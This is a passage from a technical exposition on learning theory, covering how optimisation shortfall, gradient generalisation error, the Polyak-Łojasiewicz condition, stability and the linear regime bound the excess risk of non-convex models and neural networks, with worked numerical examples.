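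Li and Giessing (2026), in *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows*, use this comparison for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. They split the error into the difference between the run on F_n and the run on F, which contains all the sampling noise, and the distance from the run on F to w*. They prove that the difference between the runs, scaled by √n, is approximately a Gaussian process over the whole infinite run. They also estimate its covariance alongside the run, without inverting a matrix or resampling. The normal approximation holds at all times at once, so the stopping time may depend on the data. But an interval for w* is valid only if the distance from the run on F to w* is much smaller than 1/√n when the run stops.

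A second paper from November 2026, *Algorithm-aware Statistical Inference in High-dimensional Estimating Equations* (Li and Giessing, 2026), constructs intervals for the population run at step t, so they don't require convergence. It covers ordinary discrete steps, momentum and updates that set small coefficients to zero. A bootstrap perturbs the averages that enter the solver and calculates, to first order, how each perturbation spreads through the recorded run, so the solver doesn't have to be rerun for every bootstrap sample. This gives confidence bands that hold jointly over many coefficients and iterations. The joint coverage was accurate in simulations of sparse regression, classification and temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting long-run rewards.

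## Non-convex problems and neural networks

With a strongly convex loss, a solver can check whether it has met its tolerance, because F_n(w̃) exceeds the minimum of F_n by at most ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖²/(2λ). Without convexity this check fails, and we usually can't compute the gap directly because we don't know the global minimum.

The smallest two-layer network shows the problem. It multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If every training example has input 1 and label 1, half the squared loss is

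F_n(u, v) = ½(1 − uv)².

The minimum loss is zero, attained on the curve uv = 1. At u = v = 0.01, the gradient has length 0.014. If the loss were strongly convex with λ = 1, this would guarantee that the loss was within 0.0001 of its minimum, but it is actually 0.4999 above it. A program that stops when the gradient is shorter than 0.02 would stop there, although about 60 more steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1 would reduce the loss to 0.005.

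One certificate still works for non-convex problems. If the loss is never negative, its minimum is at least zero, so the shortfall ρ is at most the training loss. A network with training loss 0.001 therefore has ρ ≤ 0.001. This bound is useful for many image classifiers, but not for language models trained for about one pass over the data, because their training loss stays far above zero.

### From the training gradient to the population gradient

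Gradient descent can make the training gradient small without convexity. If F_n is β-smooth, a step with η = 1/β lowers it by at least ‖∇F_n(w_t)‖²/(2β). The total decrease cannot exceed F_n(w_0) − F_n(ŵ), so within T steps some parameter satisfies

‖∇F_n(w_t)‖² ≤ 2β[F_n(w_0) − F_n(ŵ)]/T.

With β = 1 and an initial shortfall of 1, a gradient of length 0.01 takes at most 20,000 steps, and the solver can see when it has got there. For predictions we need the gradient of F, which satisfies

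‖∇F(w̃)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖ + ‖∇F(w̃) − ∇F_n(w̃)‖.

The last term is the gradient generalisation error. As with the loss, we can bound it for every parameter at once or only for the solver's output.

For smooth losses on a ball, a finite net of parameters gives a uniform bound of order √(d/n) on the gap between empirical and population gradients. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, remove the dependence on the dimension d when the loss depends on a linear score w·x. The gradient on one example is then the input x multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Their chain rule for Rademacher complexity bounds the contributions of the derivatives and the inputs separately, and each is of order 1/√n if the inputs and parameters have bounded norm.

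This argument needs the slope to change gradually. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of neural networks, outputs max{s, 0}, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient then depends on which side of a plane each example lies on, and in high dimensions some w can split the examples between the two sides in almost any way. Foster and colleagues show that even for a single ReLU, the Rademacher complexity of the gradients can be of order √(d/n), capped at a constant. They recover a dimension-free bound if few examples lie close to the plane. When the share of examples within a normalised distance γ of the plane is at most √γ, the bound is of order n^(−1/12), which is still 0.46 for n = 10,000.

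Stability avoids the maximum over all parameters. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the gradient at the solver's output by at most γ, on any example, and that these gradients have length at most L. Let v be the variance of single-example gradients at w̃. In their November 2026 paper, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖∇F(w̃) − ∇F_n(w̃)‖ ≤ 84γ log(e²/δ) + 2√(v log(e²/δ)/n) + 4L log(e²/δ)/n.

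Earlier bounds had an extra factor of log n on the first term. Without that factor, the bound is 0.089 in any dimension for n = 10,000, γ = 1/n, v = L = 1 and δ = 0.05. But γ has to be derived by analysing the solver, and for SGD on non-convex losses the known argument requires step sizes that shrink like 1/t.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

A small population gradient is useful only if it implies a small excess risk. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition says that it does. For some μ > 0 and every w,

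F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ).

A λ-strongly convex function satisfies this condition with μ = λ, but convexity isn't necessary. The function w² + 3 sin² w is non-convex, with curvature between −4 and 8, but its slope is zero only at w = 0, and it satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17. At w = 2.2, for example, the function is 6.80 above its minimum, and the right-hand side is 7.02. The condition rules out local minima and saddle points with risk above the global minimum, but it allows many global minimisers.

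If F satisfies PL, gradient transfer gives

F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ (1/μ)[‖∇F_n(w̃)‖² + ‖∇F(w̃) − ∇F_n(w̃)‖²].

The main advantage of this approach is that F_n itself need not satisfy PL. With the uniform bound √(d/n), a solver that reaches a training gradient of order √(d/n) has excess risk of order d/(μn).

Foster and colleagues apply this to a classifier that predicts probabilities s(w·x), where s is the logistic function, and scores them with the squared loss (s(w·x) − y)². The loss is non-convex because it flattens out for confident wrong predictions. Assume that the model is correct, so the true probability of y = 1 is s(w*·x), and that inputs have length at most 1. The excess risk of w is then the average of [s(w·x) − s(w*·x)]². A short calculation shows why the gradient controls it:

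1. The product ∇F(w)·(w − w*) is the average of 2[s(w·x) − s(w*·x)] s′(w·x) (w·x − w*·x).
2. Let c be the smallest slope of s on the allowed range. The largest slope is ¼, so the two differences have the same sign and their product is at least 4[s(w·x) − s(w*·x)]². The average is therefore at least 8c[F(w) − F(w*)].
3. On a ball of radius R, the distance from w to w* is at most 2R, so F(w) − F(w*) ≤ R‖∇F(w)‖/(4c).

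This condition is weaker, with the gradient to the first power, and it holds in any dimension. If the inputs vary by at least λ in every direction, the excess risk is also at least c²λ‖w − w*‖². Replacing 2R with this bound gives the PL condition with μ = 32c⁴λ.

When λ is of order 1/d, a point with a training gradient of order 1/√n achieves excess risk ε once n is of order 1/ε² or d/ε, whichever is smaller. This sample size is optimal up to constants. The result holds for any solver that stays in the ball, and a suitable ridge penalty removes that requirement for the 1/√n rate. The same approach covers robust regression with losses that level off for outliers, provided the noise is symmetric.

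The guarantee weakens quickly as R grows. For R = 1, c is 0.197 and the factor R/(4c) is 1.3. For R = 10, c is 0.000045 and the factor is about 55,000, so a population gradient of 0.01 gives no useful bound.

Scaman, Even and colleagues (2024) show in *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles* that accessing the data only through gradients wastes little information. Under a mild condition, the worst-case excess risk of any method restricted in this way is at least the squared error of the best gradient estimate, divided by 2μ. They prove this for strongly convex problems and extend it to smooth non-convex ones that satisfy PL. For independent examples, mini-batch gradient descent matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, using each example once apart from one used for a warm-up.

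### Rates of 1/n² when there is little noise

Squaring the gradient error can give a rate faster than 1/n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume that F satisfies PL at the solver's outputs and that the variance of single-example gradients at w is at most v_0 + v_1[F(w) − F(w*)]. If n is at least of order (v_1/μ) log(1/δ), the excess risk of a deterministic solver is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

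(1/μ)[‖∇F_n(w̃)‖² + v_0 log(1/δ)/n + (L²/n² + γ²) log²(1/δ)].

For a fixed δ, the bound is of order 1/n² if the training gradient, the stability γ and v_0 are all of order 1/n. The condition on v_0 is the restrictive one. For non-negative β-smooth losses, we can take v_0 = 2βF(w*), so the best parameter w* must fit almost perfectly, with a risk of about 0.0001 for n = 10,000.

Mean estimation shows that this restriction is necessary. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sample mean makes the training gradient exactly zero and has γ = 2/n, but its excess risk is at least 1/(4n) with probability at least 1/12, because v_0 = 1 for every n.

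The proved coefficient of γ² is 56,448. For δ = 0.05, γ = 1/n and v_0 = 1, the stability term is larger than the noise term until n reaches about 35,000.

A second theorem puts the PL condition on the training loss and doesn't require stability. It assumes non-negative losses that are β-smooth on the whole space, gradients at w* of length at most L, and one μ that works for almost every sample. Let v* be the gradient variance at w*, and let κ = β/μ. If n ≥ 4κ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every parameter with training shortfall at most ρ satisfies

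F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ 28βv* log(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 20βL² log²(6/δ)/(μ²n²) + 2κρ.

The last term, 2κρ, is the same linear function of ρ as for smooth, strongly convex losses. If the training loss satisfies PL and we know μ, we can again bound ρ from the gradient norm, since ρ ≤ ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖²/(2μ). Gradient descent with η = 1/β multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/κ per step. With β = 1, μ = 0.1 and an initial shortfall of 1, 116 steps bring 2κρ below 0.0001. For L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the other two terms depend strongly on the noise.

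| n | v* = 1 | v* = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.34 | 0.00059 |
| 100,000 | 0.134 | 0.0000059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0134 | 0.000000059 |

A particular minimiser need not be stable under the PL condition, just as it need not be under quadratic growth. Zhu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that PL and smoothness make exact minimisers stable, but Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen disprove this with a loss whose minimisers form a curve.

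They also show that the ordinary PL condition does not guarantee small excess risk on a bounded set, even for an exact empirical minimiser. In one example, j is a random index from 1 to 2n and the loss is 1 − u + (1 − v_j)²/4, with u between 0 and 1 and each v_j between −1 and 1. The slope in u is always −1, so the gradient has norm at least 1 everywhere, including at the minimum u = 1 on the boundary, and PL holds trivially. But an exact empirical minimiser may set v_j = −1 at every unseen index. A sample of size n leaves at least half the indices unseen, so the excess risk is then at least ½. For bounded sets, their theorem instead uses only the part of the gradient along which the loss can still decrease within the set.

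Neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions globally. For the two-weight network,

‖∇F_n‖² = 2(u² + v²)F_n,

so PL holds with μ = u² + v² away from the origin and fails at the origin. The curvature also grows with the weights, so no β works on the whole plane. Foster and colleagues list networks with one hidden layer, residual networks without non-linearities and matrix factorisation among the problems with a population condition of this type. In some of these it holds only near a solution, and usually it needs assumptions about the inputs. One μ for almost every sample is also a strong requirement, because a rare feature can again limit μ to order 1/n, and then n ≥ 4κ fails.

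### Leaving the shortfall in the bound

Another approach makes no claim about the solver and keeps its unknown optimisation error in the final bound. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) takes this approach for deep ReLU networks with a limited number of non-zero weights. The target is a composition of simpler functions, each of which may depend on only a few variables. The best-fitting network achieves the best possible rate for such targets, up to logarithmic factors. For a sum of ten functions of one input each, with two derivatives, that rate is n^(−4/5), or 0.0006 for n = 10,000. For an arbitrary function of ten inputs with two derivatives, it is n^(−2/7), or 0.07 for the same n.

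If the expected shortfall is below the statistical rate, it doesn't affect the order of the error. If it is well above, the prediction error lies between two constant multiples of the shortfall. A lower bound of this kind may seem surprising, since stopping early can improve predictions. It follows from the basic inequality with nothing thrown away:

F(w̃) − F(w*) = [F_n(w̃) − F_n(ŵ)] − [F_n(w*) − F_n(ŵ)] + G(w̃).

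The first bracket is the shortfall of w̃, and the second is the shortfall of w*, which measures how far the exact minimiser can fit noise. A limited class keeps the second bracket and the fluctuation G small. A network that predicts as well as w* must therefore have nearly the lowest training loss, and one with a shortfall of 0.05 cannot have an error near 0.0006. Early stopping can still help, but by at most the estimation error. In benign underfitting, however, the dimension was so high that G could cancel a large shortfall.

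*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends explicit shortfall terms to the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and to more general estimators. It measures error as a distance, so the shortfall is negligible when it is far below the square of the statistical error. The paper suggests this is usually the case in practice, because overparametrised networks reach training losses close to zero.

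Using a network large enough to fit noisy labels exactly eliminates the shortfall but makes the second bracket large, and the statistical bound no longer applies. Schmidt-Hieber measures the shortfall against the best network with a prescribed number of non-zero weights, a class that ordinary gradient descent doesn't search.

*The Restricted Isometry of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives another way to avoid using the unknown minimum. It bounds the risk of every shallow network whose training loss is below a given level, so applying the bound requires only the training loss the solver reached. The proof requires the sample to preserve the size of differences between all networks in the class simultaneously, so the required sample size again depends on the size of the class.

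### Within a factor of the minimum

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, use a relative tolerance. They consider two-layer classifiers with W hidden units, p inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight between −1 and 1. The training loss must be at most q times its minimum. The data must be simple enough that some network with W_0 units classifies every example correctly with a score of at least c. Write a for the Lipschitz constant of the activation, which is 1 for ReLU. For W > W_0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every such near-minimiser is at most of order

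qW_0/(cW) + a p(W_0 + c)√log(4p)/(c√n) + √(log(2/δ)/n).

Unlike a uniform convergence bound, this bound never increases as the network gets wider. A wide network can hold about W/W_0 copies of the small one side by side, and their scores add up, so the achievable score grows in proportion to W. The complexity of the class also grows in proportion to W, so W cancels from the second term.

The bound can require very large samples. With W_0 = 100, c = 1, p = 10, W = 10,000 and the hidden constant set to 1, the first term is 0.02 for q = 2, but bringing the second term down to 0.02 takes about 9 billion examples. The two classes must also lie a positive distance apart, which excludes label noise, and nobody knows W_0 or c for a real dataset. Yu and colleagues show that some dependence on W_0 is unavoidable, because for certain distributions any minimiser predicts badly with fewer than order W_0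 examples. For deeper networks they prove only that sufficient sizes exist.

Requiring the training loss to be within a factor q of the minimum is also stricter than it looks. In this example, 99 copies of the small network fit side by side and together give every example a score of at least 99. The minimum of the logistic loss is then at most about 10⁻⁴³, so coming within a factor of 2 of it requires an absolute error of at most about 10⁻⁴³. A training loss of 0.001, which most people would consider excellent, would correspond to a q of at least 10⁴⁰ and make the bound vacuous. Yu and colleagues correctly describe their condition as much easier to meet than exact minimisation, but ordinary training doesn't meet it at this width.

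### Networks trained by gradient descent

A complete guarantee would show that gradient descent, started from the network's initial weights, fits the data and produces a network that predicts well. The best-understood case is a network whose weights stay close to their initial values. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call this the linear regime because the network's predictions are almost linear in its weights.

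Let J be the n × d matrix of derivatives of the network's predictions on the training inputs, and let e be the list of training errors. For half the squared loss, F_n = ‖e‖²/(2n) and the gradient has length ‖Jᵀe‖/n. If J stretches every vector in the relevant directions by at least s, meaning ‖Jᵀe‖ ≥ s‖e‖, then

‖∇F_n‖² ≥ (2s²/n)F_n.

This is PL with μ = s²/n and minimum zero. It requires at least as many weights as examples, a condition that many practical networks do meet. The rest of the argument keeps s from collapsing during training:

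1. Let s_0 be the value of s at the start, and suppose J changes at rate at most M. Within distance s_0/(2M) of the start, s is at least s_0/2.
2. While the run stays in this region, a run with infinitesimal steps travels at most 2‖e_0‖/s_0 in total, where e_0 is the initial list of errors.
3. If M‖e_0‖ < s_0²/4, this distance is too short to leave the region, so the training loss decreases exponentially to zero.

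These conditions determine how wide the network must be. As an example, consider a network with a smooth activation whose second derivative is at most 1, inputs of length 1, labels ±1 and initial predictions of zero. Only the first layer is trained, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√W. Then M is at most √(n/W) and ‖e_0‖ is √n. Even with the favourable value s_0² = 1, the third condition requires W > 16n², or more than 1.6 billion units for 10,000 examples. Since μ is then 1/(4n), reducing the loss by a factor of 10,000 on those examples takes about 370,000 steps at step size 1.

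Multiplying the network's output by a large constant relaxes the width condition, because s_0² grows faster than M. The weights then move even less, and the network learns hardly any new features. Bartlett and colleagues point out that wide networks with a smaller and perhaps more realistic initialisation behave essentially differently.

Statistically, a network in the linear regime behaves like kernel regression with the network's derivatives at initialisation as features. The stopping times for kernel regression then apply, as long as the error from the linear approximation is smaller than the statistical error. Continuing to zero training loss also fits the noise. Bartlett and colleagues review cases in which this does little harm, because the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that only fits noise. This requires many low-variance directions in which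 to fit the noise.

A guarantee based on the step size η doesn't require the weights to stay near their initial values. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 2/η, because each step would overshoot by more than the remaining distance. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) bounds the error at stable minima, where the curvature is at most 2/η, for inputs spread uniformly over a ball in p dimensions and a sufficiently regular target. The bound on the average squared distance from the target at the n training inputs is of order n^(−(p+3)/(2p²+6p+3)), with factors that depend on η, p and the noise. With those factors set to 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.035 for p = 1, 0.13 for p = 2 and 0.63 for p = 10.

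The theorem implies that, for large samples, gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle at an exact fit in this setting. This is because a network that fits every noisy label exactly has an average squared distance from the true function equal to the average squared noise, which doesn't shrink with n. But the theorem assumes that training ends at a stable minimum where the network fits every label at least as closely as the true function does. It doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches such a minimum, or how many steps that would take.

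Practitioners can measure the training loss and estimate the gradient and largest curvature. Networks often reach low training loss and have more weights than training examples. But practitioners cannot assume that a network of ordinary width stays in the linear regime, and they mostly cannot verify the data conditions in these theorems (a correct model, separated classes or uniform inputs).

### When minimisers differ in test loss

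A guarantee that holds for every near-minimiser of the training error may be uninformative for a network when some near-minimisers generalise well and others badly. Suppose the population consists of 20,000 equally likely inputs, each with one of two labels, and a network can fit any labelling of them. A sample of 10,000 draws misses about 61% of the inputs. Some setting of the weights fits the whole sample and mislabels every other input, so it has training error zero and test error 61%. Another setting labels every input correctly, so it also has training error zero, and no bound based only on training error can distinguish the two.

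The objection is correct for such networks, but the theorems assume conditions under which it cannot arise. If the PL theorem for the training loss applies, all exact minimisers have small excess risk, so minimisers with widely differing risks would show that an assumption fails. Yu and colleagues exclude the bad solutions by requiring a very small training loss. With bounded weights and enough data, a network cannot reach a logistic loss of 10⁻⁴³ on the sample while mislabelling most of the population. Their near-minimisers are therefore a much smaller set than the networks that merely classify the training data correctly.

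For most networks in use, the more plausible explanation is that training favours some minimisers over others. In the linear model with the unseen feature, for example, gradient descent started from zero leaves that feature's weight at zero. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that deep learning works through an implicit preference of this kind, and review proofs for simpler models. A guarantee based on this preference has to analyse the solver itself, as stability bounds do.

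Repeated training runs can reveal some of the variation in test loss among near-minimisers of the training loss. If two runs both have training loss within ρ of the minimum but their test losses are 0.1 and 0.4, any valid excess-risk bound for all ρ-minimisers must be at least about 0.3. Similar test losses across runs are weaker evidence that the variation is small, because the same solver may miss the same bad minimisers every time.
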